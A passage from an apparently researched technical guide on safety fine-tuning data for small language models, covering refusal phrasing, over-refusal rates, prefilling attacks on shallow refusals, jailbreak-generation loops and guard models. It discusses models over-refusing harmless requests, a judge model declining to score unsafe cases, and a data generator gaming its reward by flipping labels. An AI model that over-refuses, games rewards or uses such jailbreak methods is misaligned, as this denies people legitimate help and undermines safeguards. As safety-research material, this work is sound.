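| Refusal with an alternative | I can't help you read her post. If you think she has a letter of yours, ask her or the postal service. |
| Partial help | Post thieves mostly look for full or unlocked boxes, so a lock and daily emptying prevent most thefts. |

### Comparing statements and rationales

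*Refuse without Refusal*, by Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim at POSTECH in South Korea, tests most of these forms on the same requests. They took 256 safety examples from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data, where 89% of the answers open with a refusal and then explain it. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite the answers in each form, changing as little wording as possible. They then added 1,024 general examples from Alpaca and fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

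The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after training on each form. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while XSTest and OKTest contain borderline ones.

| Form of the training answers | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Statement first, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
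| Statement in the middle | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Statement last | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale only, generic | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Rationale only, request-specific | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the opening statement raised the share of XSTest questions answered from 39% to 71%, and naming the requested action in the rationale raised it to 80%. Developers who want every refusal to be explicit can instead move the statement to the end, which gave about two-thirds of the benefit of removing it. The other three models also did best with request-specific rationales.

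Length does not explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, the answers were about as long as the bare statements (98 characters on average, against 89), but Llama still answered 74% of the XSTest questions. A phone can also generate one sentence more quickly than a full rationale.

The experiment may exaggerate the benefit. For borderline requests, the judge counted any answer containing a refusal or disclaimer as a refusal, even if the answer went on to help fully. For example, one model answered a question about shooting a goal by apologising that it had no physical abilities, then gave sensible tips. Part of the gap may therefore come from annoying apologies and disclaimers rather than withheld help.

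The training data also contained at least one harmless request, about what happens if you put a fork in a microwave. The training answer declines and then explains the danger, so removing the refusal statement leaves a good answer. Removing these statements can therefore fix wrongly refused examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Costs, and results for small models

Kim and Kim repeated the main comparison on two small models and two very large ones. The next table compares answers with the statement first and answers with only a rationale.

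| Model | XSTest answered: statement first | XSTest answered: rationale only | MaliciousInstruct answered: statement first | MaliciousInstruct answered: rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 47% | 66% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% | 72% | 2% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 65% | 2% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 75% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 68% | 3% | 3% |
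| Llama-3.1-70B | 50% | 75% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 79% | 2% | 3% |

The small models improved by 19 and 25 points, no more than the larger ones, so this experiment gives no evidence that the wording of answers matters more for smaller models.

MaliciousInstruct has only 100 requests, so a single answer changes a model's rate by one percentage point. Still, six of the eight models answered more harmful requests without the statement and none answered fewer, which suggests that leaving it out does make models slightly less safe. AdvBench shows no such pattern. GPT-5.1, the second judge, scored only the four medium-sized models' answers. By its judgments, the only increase was in Llama's rate on MaliciousInstruct, from 0% to 2%.

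For Gemma-2-2B, the trade could still be worthwhile. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful and 5% of the rest are borderline. At the measured rates, the model would answer five more harmful requests and refuse about 94 fewer borderline ones. The trade would be worthwhile unless one harmful answer did more than about 19 times as much damage as one needless refusal.

The researchers also ran four tests that include jailbreaks and six tests of general ability on the medium-sized models. These are the averages:

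| Model | ASR: statement only | ASR: statement first | ASR: rationale only | Ability: statement only | Ability: statement first | Ability: rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 21% | 20% | 53.9% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 16% | 15% | 46.2% | 47.1% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 14% | 13% | 55.9% | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 16% | 15% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 58.7% |

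Removing the statement did not make the models easier to jailbreak, but removing the rationale did for three of the four. Kim and Kim call the differences in general ability negligible, which is fair for the averages but not for every test. Without the statement, Qwen's score on school mathematics fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, while Gemma's rose from 58.5% to 65.0%. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, the changes look more like chance differences between training runs than an effect of removing the statement, but a developer whose product needs arithmetic should check its scores.

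Training on refusal statements alone did more damage as the number of examples grew. When the safety examples increased from 256 to 2,048, alongside the same 1,024 general examples, the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 48% to 16%. With rationales alone, it stayed at about 70%. Qwen2.5-7B's share fell in both cases, from 31% to 20% with statements and from 65% to 54% with rationales.

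### Why a stock opening might cause over-refusal

Kim and Kim propose that if nearly every answer to a harmful request begins with "I'm sorry, but I can't", the model can learn to produce that opening whenever a request contains a word such as "kill", regardless of what the user wants. A request-specific rationale has no fixed beginning, so the model has to use more of the request to write it.

The best evidence comes from changing where the opening appears. In one experiment, the researchers added a refusal statement only to the training answers whose requests contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, and its results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" questions hardly changed. The same happened with the other words and models, but the effect was not always limited to the chosen word.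 Llama's answer rate for "money" questions fell from 60% to 42% even when the statements were added to answers about a different word. Each word had only 50 test questions, so a change of a few points means little.

Even an opening that isn't a refusal can lower the XSTest rate. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every rationale lowered Llama's rate from 71% to 44%, and the other three models' rates by 11 to 20 points. The phrase appeared only in the safety answers, so the models may have learned to follow it with a warning. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised Llama's rate from 39% to 55% but did not raise Gemma's. It also increased Mistral's harmful answers on AdvBench from 1% to 10%.

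Measurements inside the model are weaker evidence. Models trained with the statement were far more certain of their first token, but any fixed opening would have that effect. The researchers also blanked out one word of a request at a time to see which words most affected this certainty. For Llama trained with the statement, the most influential word looked risky in 48 of 79 XSTest questions and was uninformative in another 24. For the rationale-only version, it was a meaningful word in 78 of the 79. People sorted the words by hand, and the test measures certainty about the first token, not whether the word caused a refusal.

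Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found a similar shortcut in the requests. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest, so that breaking into a filing cabinet became accessing one legally. After SFT on refusals mixed with Alpaca examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused 71% of these harmless versions, compared with 4% before. Training with 248 matched harmless requests caused much less over-refusal than training with about 22,000 Alpaca examples. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the model refused 59% of requests instead of nearly all of them. But this also raised ASR on one harmful test from 1.4% to 8.0%. Even with good answers, then, the training data still needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

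### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

A stock opening also makes refusals easy to bypass. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore appear to succeed by changing little more than the first few words.

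For a harmful answer h to a request x,

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by lowering the probability of its opening. Prefilling supplies that opening, so only the probability of the continuation matters, and training has hardly changed it. Qi and colleagues compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's at each position in a harmful answer and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens. The attack success rate was 42.1% when they supplied five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% when they supplied 40.

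*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Once a refusal has begun, the model already predicts the rest well, so the later tokens contribute little to training.

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on 256 "safety recovery examples", in which the answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In the letterbox case, one might read: "First, wait until she leaves for work. I can't help you read someone else's post." Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. Otherwise, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learned to produce only the refusal. ASR fell to 2.8% with five tokens supplied and 4.5% with 40. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary requests, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

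Ordinary requests don't reveal much about over-refusal, though. When Xue and colleagues trained the same Llama model with a similar recipe for deepening refusals, its refusal rate on their harmless rewritten requests rose from 22% to 67%.

Another option is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced the preference pairs in stages, which suppressed harmful text at tokens 20 to 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models.

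Kim and Kim did not test prefilling, and their jailbreak results show no clear sign that rationale-only training also produces deeper refusals, even though it removes the stock opening. Nobody seems to have combined the two ideas by following a harmful opening with a request-specific rationale. Qi and colleagues' models all had about 7 billion parameters.

### Safe completions

Refusals and rationales are both based on the idea that the model should turn down the request. OpenAI's safe completions instead limit what the answer may contain. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the first approach by comparing two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutral-sounding request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

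Their training data has three kinds of answer: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance without operational detail when the subject is restricted, and a refusal with a reason and an alternative when no part is safe to answer. If a user says they intend to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information. Under this rule, the partial help in the letterbox table would suit someone who asks how thieves steal post, but not someone who says they plan to read a neighbour's post.

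After SFT, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers and receives a score for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both terms range from 0 to 1. A detailed harmful answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with a useful alternative might get a reward of 0.6.

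OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training on otherwise matched models similar to o4-mini. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. In automatic grading, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though its unsafe answers were generally less severe.

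*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a format for such answers that needs only SFT. The response names the safe and unsafe readings of an ambiguous request, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one, and closes with a short reminder. This format would suit a question about how to open a letterbox when the user doesn't say whose it is. The paper's evaluation counts "safe partial compliance" separately from refusal and full compliance.

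### Can a small model do this reliably?

No published experiment seems to have compared safe completions with refusals as training data for models below 5 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues call their method "especially well-suited to stronger models", and they tested it only on OpenAI models.

The indirect evidence is discouraging. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that accept images, found that the GPT-5 family gave safe completions in only 7.9% of cases on average. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the family, had the highest rate, at 12.9%, but was also the least robust to slight changes in the input. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which uses persuasive jailbreaks in Indian languages, when Gemma3-4B failed to refuse, it tended to give a full harmful answer rather than just a hint. Neither result comes from small models trained on this kind of data, so neither rules out success.

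Training on helpful refusals can make even a much larger model's refusals formulaic. For *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 supportive refusals for subjects such as self-harm and violence and matched them to 8,019 requests. A 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on this data almost always refused and suggested outside help, but its answers became less relevant and the training generalised poorly to other subjects.

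Partial help is probably the hardest kind of answer for a small model to write, because the model has to judge how much detail is too much in each sentence as it writes. A short rationale specific to the request is easier, and Kim and Kim's results suggest that models of 2 to 3 billion parameters can learn from rationales. It is also fairly safe to add an alternative that needs no dangerous knowledge, such as contacting the postal service.

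### Checks for editing a dataset

An editor can apply these checks to the answers before training. The first three follow from the experiments on rationales, and the rest deal with wrongly refused requests and unsafe or irrelevant help.

1. **Count the openings.** List the first five words of every answer. If an opening is common in the safety answers and rare in the general ones, cut it, vary it or move it to the end. This includes polite openings such as "Thank you for asking!"
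2. **Hide the request.** Someone who reads only the rationale should be able to tell what the user asked for. If "this kind of behaviour" could refer to anything, name the action.
3. **Delete the refusal statement.** The remaining text should still decline to help. If nothing remains, write a one-sentence reason.
4. **Look for harmless requests.** A question about the dangers of a fork in a microwave needs a direct answer. For each risky word that recurs in the harmful requests, check that the dataset also has harmless requests with that word and helpful answers.
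5. **Read the alternatives as an attacker would.** Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, define the leakage rate as the share of answers offering an alternative in which that alternative is unsafe. If 80% of answers offer one and 10% of those leak, only 72% of answers offer a safe alternative.
6. **Remove the opening before using a guard model.** *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that a refusal phrase at the start of a harmful answer could make each of seven guard models label it harmless. Run the guard on the answer with and without its refusal statement, and have a person read any answer whose label changes.
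7. **Swap the alternatives between requests.** If the advice fits an unrelated request just as well, it is probably a template. Rewrite it for the person who asked, or leave it out.

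## Generating harmful requests and preference pairs automatically

Even a carefully edited dataset covers only the requests its developers thought of, and whether a model refuses can depend on small details. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned harmful requests into templates, made several versions of each by filling in different details, and tested them on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Testing only one version of each template would have missed about half of the templates that could draw a harmful answer. A fixed dataset often has only one version of each request, chosen without knowing which versions a particular model gets wrong.

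Another weakness of fixed preference pairs is that other models usually wrote the answers. If a small model would never have written either answer, learning which is better may not change its behaviour much.

### The generation loop

Developers can instead let the model's own mistakes decide what it trains on:

1. Collect seed requests that cover every kind of harm the model should refuse.
2. Have a language model vary them. A seed about a neighbour's letterbox might become a request about a flatmate's parcel or a colleague's payslip.
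3. Have the model in training write several answers to each new request.
4. Score every answer for safety and helpfulness.
5. Keep the informative cases, where at least one answer is harmful or the answers differ clearly in quality.
6. Train on these cases, using SFT on good answers or DPO on pairs of a better and a worse answer.
7. Repeat with the updated model.

Step 5 concentrates the training on requests that the model handles inconsistently. If the model answers a request harmfully with probability p, the chance that m answers include both a harmful and a safe one is

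1 − pᵐ − (1 − p)ᵐ

If a model answers a request harmfully 50% of the time, four independently sampled answers have an 87.5% chance of including both a safe and a harmful one, which can then form a preference pair. If it answers harmfully only 5% of the time, the chance falls to 18.5%. Requests the model already handles well therefore rarely produce a pair, so later rounds of training tend to yield less data. A request the model always answers harmfully produces no pair either, and the developer has to get a safe answer from somewhere else.

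### Earlier datasets and repair rounds

Earlier datasets supplied many of the parts used in these loops. To build WildJailbreak, *WildTeaming at Scale* started with 16,854 harmful requests from real chatbot conversations, written by users who had not been asked to test the chatbots. It used GPT-4 to identify the jailbreak tactics in each request, then grouped the tactics into about 5,700 clusters. Another model combined these tactics with plain harmful requests, and two classifiers removed results that were off topic or no longer harmful. The real jailbreaks used about six tactics each, while requests sampled from three older safety datasets used about two.

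*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used invented characters to vary the requests. A model with its safety training removed wrote scenarios for 14 kinds of harm, then characters who might appear in them, then requests in each character's voice. For the TRIDENT-Edge set, the team also applied known jailbreak methods to the requests and kept a jailbroken version only if it got past Llama-3.1-8B. The set is therefore partly tailored to that model, which is also the only one the team fine-tuned on it.

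Microsoft repeated the cycle for its Phi-3 models, the smallest of which has 3.8 billion parameters. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), in each round Microsoft prepared safety data, trained the models with SFT and DPO, ran automatic tests, gave promising versions to an independent red team (people who try to make a model misbehave), and identified weaknesses to repair in the next round. Several rounds reduced harmful content by 75% on average. The test used requests from the red team, whose findings had also guided the repairs, so the reduction on unfamiliar requests may be smaller. The finished 3.8-billion-parameter model had H = 75.0% and B = 23.2% on XSTest, but without figures from before the repairs, we can't tell how much they contributed to over-refusal.

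Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives much less detail about a newer family, whose two smallest models have 2.3 and 4.5 billion effective parameters (5 and 8 billion in total). It mentions "train-time mitigations" and removing unsafe answers from the post-training data, but not how Google generated safety data. It reports that Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3 in every category, with few unjustified refusals, but does not give the rates.

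### Self-MOA, a loop for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters

In March 2026, Saha and colleagues at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore tested a complete loop, called Self-MOA (Self Multi-Objective Alignment), on four small models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The models' developers had already trained all four to follow instructions.

The team first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning each model on 15,582 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. These "reset" models were the baseline. The loop then ran for 15 rounds, starting from 12,400 harmful requests from public datasets.

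In each round, one helper model wrote variations of 1,000 sampled requests, and a second reworded the variations to make their purpose less obvious. The small model wrote several answers to each reworded request. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored the answers for safety, and a 13-billion-parameter model scored them for helpfulness. Requests that drew an answer both harmful and helpful became training data for the two helpers, which learned to find the small model's current weaknesses.

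#### How the answers become pairs

The pairing follows four rules:

1. Skip a request if its answers have almost the same scores for both safety and helpfulness.
2. Rank the remaining answers by helpfulness. Pair the most helpful with the least helpful, the second most helpful with the second least helpful, and so on.
3. Keep a pair if the difference in helpfulness or in safety is greater than 0.1.
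4. Mark the more helpful answer as preferred, and record the safety scores of both.

After collecting about 1,000 pairs, the team trained the model on them and continued the loop with the updated model. Llama and Gemma-3 each went through seven training stages, Gemma-2 eight and Qwen five.

The preferred answer can be the more harmful one, because only helpfulness decides which answer wins. Safety enters through the training loss, a modified form of DPO:

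−log σ( β [ r(preferred) − r(rejected) − 0.99 × (s(preferred) − s(rejected)) ] )

Here r has the same meaning as in ordinary DPO, and s is the safety score, which is higher for safer answers. The last term makes the model widen the gap between the two answers further when the preferred answer is safer, and allows a narrower one when it is less safe.

#### What the weights of 0.99 and 0.01 do

Saha and colleagues call their weights of 0.99 for safety and 0.01 for helpfulness a safety-first approach, but their loss doesn't include the 0.01. The original method divides everything inside the loss's square brackets by the helpfulness weight. The team removed this division because it made the training updates too large. Removing it has the same effect as making β one hundred times smaller.

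Every pair still trains the model towards the more helpful answer, and the safety term changes only how strongly it does so, so the 0.99 coefficient doesn't give safety 99% of the influence. At the start of training, the strength is proportional to σ(0.99 × β × d), where d is the preferred answer's safety score minus the rejected one's. If the scores run from 0 to 1, then with β = 1 this factor is 0.73 when the preferred answer is completely safe and the other completely unsafe, and 0.27 in the opposite case. With β = 0.1, a common choice for DPO, safety hardly matters because the two factors are 0.52 and 0.48.

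Self-MOA probably works largely because the helpfulness scorer often gives a refusal that offers support or an alternative a higher score than a harmful answer. Anyone copying the method should count the pairs in which the preferred answer is the less safe one. If there are many, dropping or reversing them would be simpler than relying on the weight.

#### Comparison with 70,000 human-labelled pairs

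For comparison, the team trained the same reset models with the same kind of loss on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper's many headline percentages have different baselines and tests:

| Self-MOA compared with | Test | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset models | Six sets of harmful requests | +41.2% | −9.4% |
| Reset models | SALAD-Bench | +35.0% | +0.3% |
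| Reset models | Harmless requests | not reported | −4.1% |
| Human-labelled pairs | Six sets of harmful requests | +17.1% | −6.75% |
| Human-labelled pairs | SALAD-Bench | +12.3% | +7.5% |
| Human-labelled pairs | Harmless requests | not reported | +0.71% |
| Human-labelled pairs | Ratings by people | +7.94% | +2.67% |

The abstract reports a 12.41% safety improvement without naming a baseline. This is about the average of the three safety gains over human-labelled pairs. All the percentages are relative changes in average scores, so the 41.2% does not mean that the attack success rate fell by 41 points. The automatic tests used different scorers from those in the loop, which makes it less likely that the models had merely learned to raise their scores from the scorers used in training.

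The team's figures for data size also vary. Eight stages of 1,000 pairs make 8,000, about one-ninth of 70,000, and five stages make 5,000, or one-fourteenth. In the paper's main text, the team reports using 6 to 11 times less data, probably because a stage starts once at least 1,000 pairs are ready and so often uses more. The loop saves human labelling, but it needs computing power to write and score several answers to as many as 15,000 requests.

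The human ratings show that the results depend on the model. For each model, annotators rated answers to 30 harmful requests on a five-point scale, with one annotator per answer.

| Model | Safety: reset | Safety: Self-MOA | Safety: human-labelled pairs | Helpfulness: reset | Helpfulness: Self-MOA | Helpfulness: human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.10 | 3.20 | 2.13 | 4.37 | 4.53 | 4.53 |
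| Gemma-3-1B | 2.97 | 3.30 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 4.57 | 4.43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.43 | 3.83 | 3.37 | 4.13 | 4.43 | 4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.77 | 3.67 | 3.80 | 4.47 | 4.57 | 4.27 |

Human-labelled pairs gave safer answers on Gemma-3 and Llama, while Self-MOA did better on the other two models. Self-MOA's average advantage depends on Gemma-2, which the human-labelled pairs hardly improved. Without Gemma-2, the average safety ratings are 3.60 for Self-MOA and 3.61 for human-labelled pairs. Gemma-2 is also an outlier in the automatic tests, where Self-MOA made it 36.3% safer than the human-labelled pairs did but 27.2% less helpful on harmful requests. It would still be useful to match 70,000 human-labelled pairs with a fraction of the data, but 30 requests per model are too few to establish small differences.

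General ability, measured by the average score on four tests, changed little. The tests were MMLU, two tests of common sense, and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Model | Original | Reset | Self-MOA | Human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 61.2% | 62.2% | 63.8% | 63.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 46.2% | 48.7% | 48.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.7% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
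| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 53.7% | 53.4% |

The paper reports a 2.56% improvement over the "base" models, its name for the reset ones. The published scores show an improvement of about 0.6% over the reset models and 2.5% over the originals, so the 2.56% seems to refer to the originals. Although the average improved over the reset models, LAMBADA scores fell for all four models, by 0.8 to 5.1 points, while scores on HellaSwag, one of the common-sense tests, rose by 1.9 to 3.8 points.

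#### What the reset leaves unanswered

Starting from a reset model makes it easier to see what the loop adds, but few developers start with one. The safety results don't include the original models, so some or all of the 41.2% improvement could come from recovering what the reset removed. Saha and colleagues warn that results may differ for models that already have safety training.

The extent of over-refusal is also uncertain. The reported average for harmless requests measures helpfulness rather than refusals, and it covers ordinary instructions and questions about physical safety but not XSTest's borderline questions. A developer should run the loop on the unmodified model and measure H and B after every stage.

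The experiment also can't separate the effect of requests aimed at the model's weaknesses from the effect of using the model's own answers. Some evidence for the second effect comes from larger models. After SFT on the templates, Neuwinger and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.1% of the harmless requests in one of their tests. DPO on the model's own answers lowered this to 5.3%, while ASR rose only from 1.7% to 2.0%.

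### Synthetic data for small guard models

Similar methods can produce training data for a separate guard model, which is simpler because each example needs only a request and a label. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a guard with 300 million parameters. They generated a million requests, half safe and half unsafe, from public datasets and examples written by their own red team.

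The team measured how well unsafe requests were detected using F1, which combines precision and recall. On ToxicChat, a test made from real conversations, adding 100,000 synthetic requests to the original training data raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.59. Adding a million instead raised it only to 0.55. The team then kept only synthetic requests whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.60 to those of real requests, and F1 rose to 0.77 with less data.

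The real examples for this filter came from ToxicChat's validation set, so some of the gain reflects a better match to that test. For a car assistant, the equivalent would be a sample of real requests from drivers. The guard did well on two other tests but poorly on OpenAI's moderation test, perhaps because the training data lacked some of that test's categories.

### Languages with little data

Generation is especially attractive for languages with few safety datasets. However, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, warns that some translated datasets lose the original requests' harmful intent. Translation also misses local dangers, such as scams that exploit a particular aid agency.

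In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for ten African languages by generating situations specific to each country. The language model Grok 3 wrote two safe and two unsafe requests in English for each situation. One situation involved people impersonating aid organisations in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with a safe request about how to register a charity there and an unsafe request for help with the fraud. The researchers then machine-translated the requests, and native speakers checked the situations, labels and translations. The native speakers judged at least 98.9% of the situations plausible for nine of the languages but only 84.8% for Wolof, so checking only one language would have been misleading.

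A guard model with 270 million parameters, trained on the resulting data, could compete with models up to 30 times its size. The data also helped small models that answer requests. In Tiny Aya Earth, a multilingual model with about 3 billion parameters, SFT on plain request-answer pairs raised F1 for distinguishing safe and unsafe requests from 75.5% to 86.8% and replaced many muddled answers with proper refusals. Adding explicit safety labels to the training answers improved Tiny Aya Earth's behaviour but worsened the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted to African languages.

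Those muddled answers can pass for safe ones in a generation loop. Gemma 4's 4.5-billion-parameter model scored 82.2 out of 100 for handling risk in English and 46.3 in the African languages, while its language quality score fell from 67.4 to 24.2. If a loop counts nonsense as safe, it can train the model to write more of it, so native speakers should read some of the answers the scorer marks as safe.

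### Near-duplicates

A generator can produce thousands of requests that are variations of the same few. Both TRIDENT and Self-MOA use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlapping word sequences, to compare requests and discard those that score too high. This method misses paraphrases. For example, "How can I read my neighbour's post?" and "What's the best way to see letters sent to the woman next door?" share few words but would teach a model nearly the same thing.

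Embeddings can catch such pairs. *WildTeaming at Scale* counted attacks as distinct only if their embedding similarity was below 0.75. If the dataset keeps growing while the number of distinct clusters stays the same, the generator is repeating itself.

A useful measure of how evenly a dataset covers kinds of harm is the number of equally common categories that would be just as varied, calculated as 2 raised to the entropy of the categories in bits. By this measure, TRIDENT-Core has about 74 categories out of 100 and the best of six older datasets has about 47, based on Wu and colleagues' published figures.

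Generators trained by reinforcement learning can fail more severely. Some of those trained by Ilin and colleagues soon produced only rows of symbols or endless repetitions. Reading 20 random requests from each round would reveal this before it affected the model.

### Wrong labels

Some generated requests are not really harmful, and pairing them with refusals teaches over-refusal. When this happens, B usually rises on borderline questions with little or no rise in H. Wu and colleagues used Llama Guard to remove requests it classified as safe, but the filtered data still reflects Llama Guard's mistakes, including any tendency to flag innocent uses of alarming words.

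When developers generate harmless counterparts to harmful requests, some of the counterparts may still be harmful. Experts who checked a sample of Neuwinger and colleagues' requests agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They thought many of the supposedly harmless requests could be harmful in some contexts. A model trained to answer all of these requests might give out more information than its developer intended.

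Test sets have the same problem. Neuwinger and colleagues' judge model labeled about 20% of OR-Bench's borderline requests harmful. If those labels are right, the ideal B on that test is about 20%, not zero. But the judge may be too strict, since a smaller model from the same family refused 32% to 45% of the team's harmless requests.

Before training, two people should label at least 100 requests from each half of the data without seeing the intended labels. If they often disagree with the "harmless" label for one kind of request, the developer can remove that kind or write more cautious answers for it.

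### Scorer errors learned as truth

A loop looks for extreme scores, so it also collects the scorer's mistakes. With t as the true share of harmful answers, and s and f as the scorer's rates of correct and false alarms, the share of mistakes among the answers it flags is

f(1 − t) / [ st + f(1 − t) ]

If a scorer flags 90% of harmful answers and 3% of harmless ones, only 7% of the flagged answers are mistakes when 30% of all answers are harmful. Once training has reduced harmful answers to 2%, 62% of the flagged answers are mistakes, so a scorer that was good enough for the first round would then supply mostly wrong examples.

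Ilin and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded a generator for requests that their guard model got wrong. The generator learned to write unsafe requests when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. The resulting examples had the wrong labels, which made them look like difficult cases. After two rounds, F1 on ToxicChat had fallen from 0.69 to 0.47.

One sign of this failure is that scores from the loop's own scorer keep improving while human ratings do not. People should therefore check a sample of the kept cases after every round, because a check of the first round is weak evidence about the tenth. Ilin and colleagues also had several language models vote on each label, and dropped a request when a confident vote contradicted its label. When choosing difficult examples to train their generator, they first discarded the 20% that were hardest for the guard, since these were the most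 likely to have wrong labels.

A judge model's safety filter can also remove serious cases from the loop. In tests by Azime and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 declined or failed to judge 63% of the unsafe cases in English and 71% in African languages, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Test questions in the training data

When requests are generated as variations of seeds, the training data can contain variations of test questions even if no sentence appears in both sets. Neuwinger and colleagues produced 1.8 million requests from 2,500 seeds, an average of 720 per seed. They split the seeds first, using 2,000 and all their variations for training and keeping 500 for testing. If they had split the requests at random, almost every test request would have had variations of the same seed in the training set. Azime and colleagues split their data by situation, so their test contains only situations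 that are absent from training.

Public seed requests can also overlap with test data. Self-MOA's 12,400 seeds came from several well-known collections, and benchmarks often borrow from such collections too. The developer should record the origin of every seed and exclude any that a planned test also uses. Because removing exact matches isn't enough, the developer should also search for close matches by embedding, including across languages.

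Leakage usually produces a large improvement on the developer's own test and little improvement on an independent one. Even a split without leakage can produce this pattern, because all the requests still share one generator's style. Neuwinger and colleagues' training lowered the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 10.5% to 0.8% on new seeds from the same source. On a separate test of toxic language, the model's score worsened from 4.4 to 6.1, and over-refusal on OR-Bench rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. At least one test in each round should therefore consist of requests that people wrote independently of the loop.

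## Using a larger model as teacher

Every request in a dataset needs a good answer, and a small model often can't write one. A developer can get the answers, and the reasoning behind them, from a larger model. A small model trained on the reasoning may learn to examine a request before answering it, which could help it resist jailbreaks unlike any in its training data.

### From a written policy to training examples

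The best-known version of this method comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). A model that trains only on example answers has to infer the rules behind them, so OpenAI trained its models on reasoning that applies the written rules. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes in a letter-substitution code, asks for a way to take payments that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The o1 model decodes the message in its reasoning, identifies the trick, applies the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

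As in EASE, the teacher sees the relevant part of the policy while it reasons, a judge filters the results, and the student trains without the policy. The student must therefore have stored something about the privacy rules in its parameters to predict a sentence such as "the privacy rules forbid this". Leaving the policy out of each request saves memory and time on a phone, but changing the policy requires new data and more training.

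OpenAI used the same reasoning model as teacher and student, then added reinforcement learning with rewards from a model that could read the policy. EASE, which Shi and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, adapts the method to small models by using a larger teacher and leaving out the reinforcement learning. Its policy has eight categories, including harassment and intellectual property. Shi and colleagues instruct the teacher to cite the relevant rules, decide whether to refuse, comply or help in a safe way, and treat the policy as its own memory rather than part of the user's message.

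### Does a stronger teacher make a safer student?

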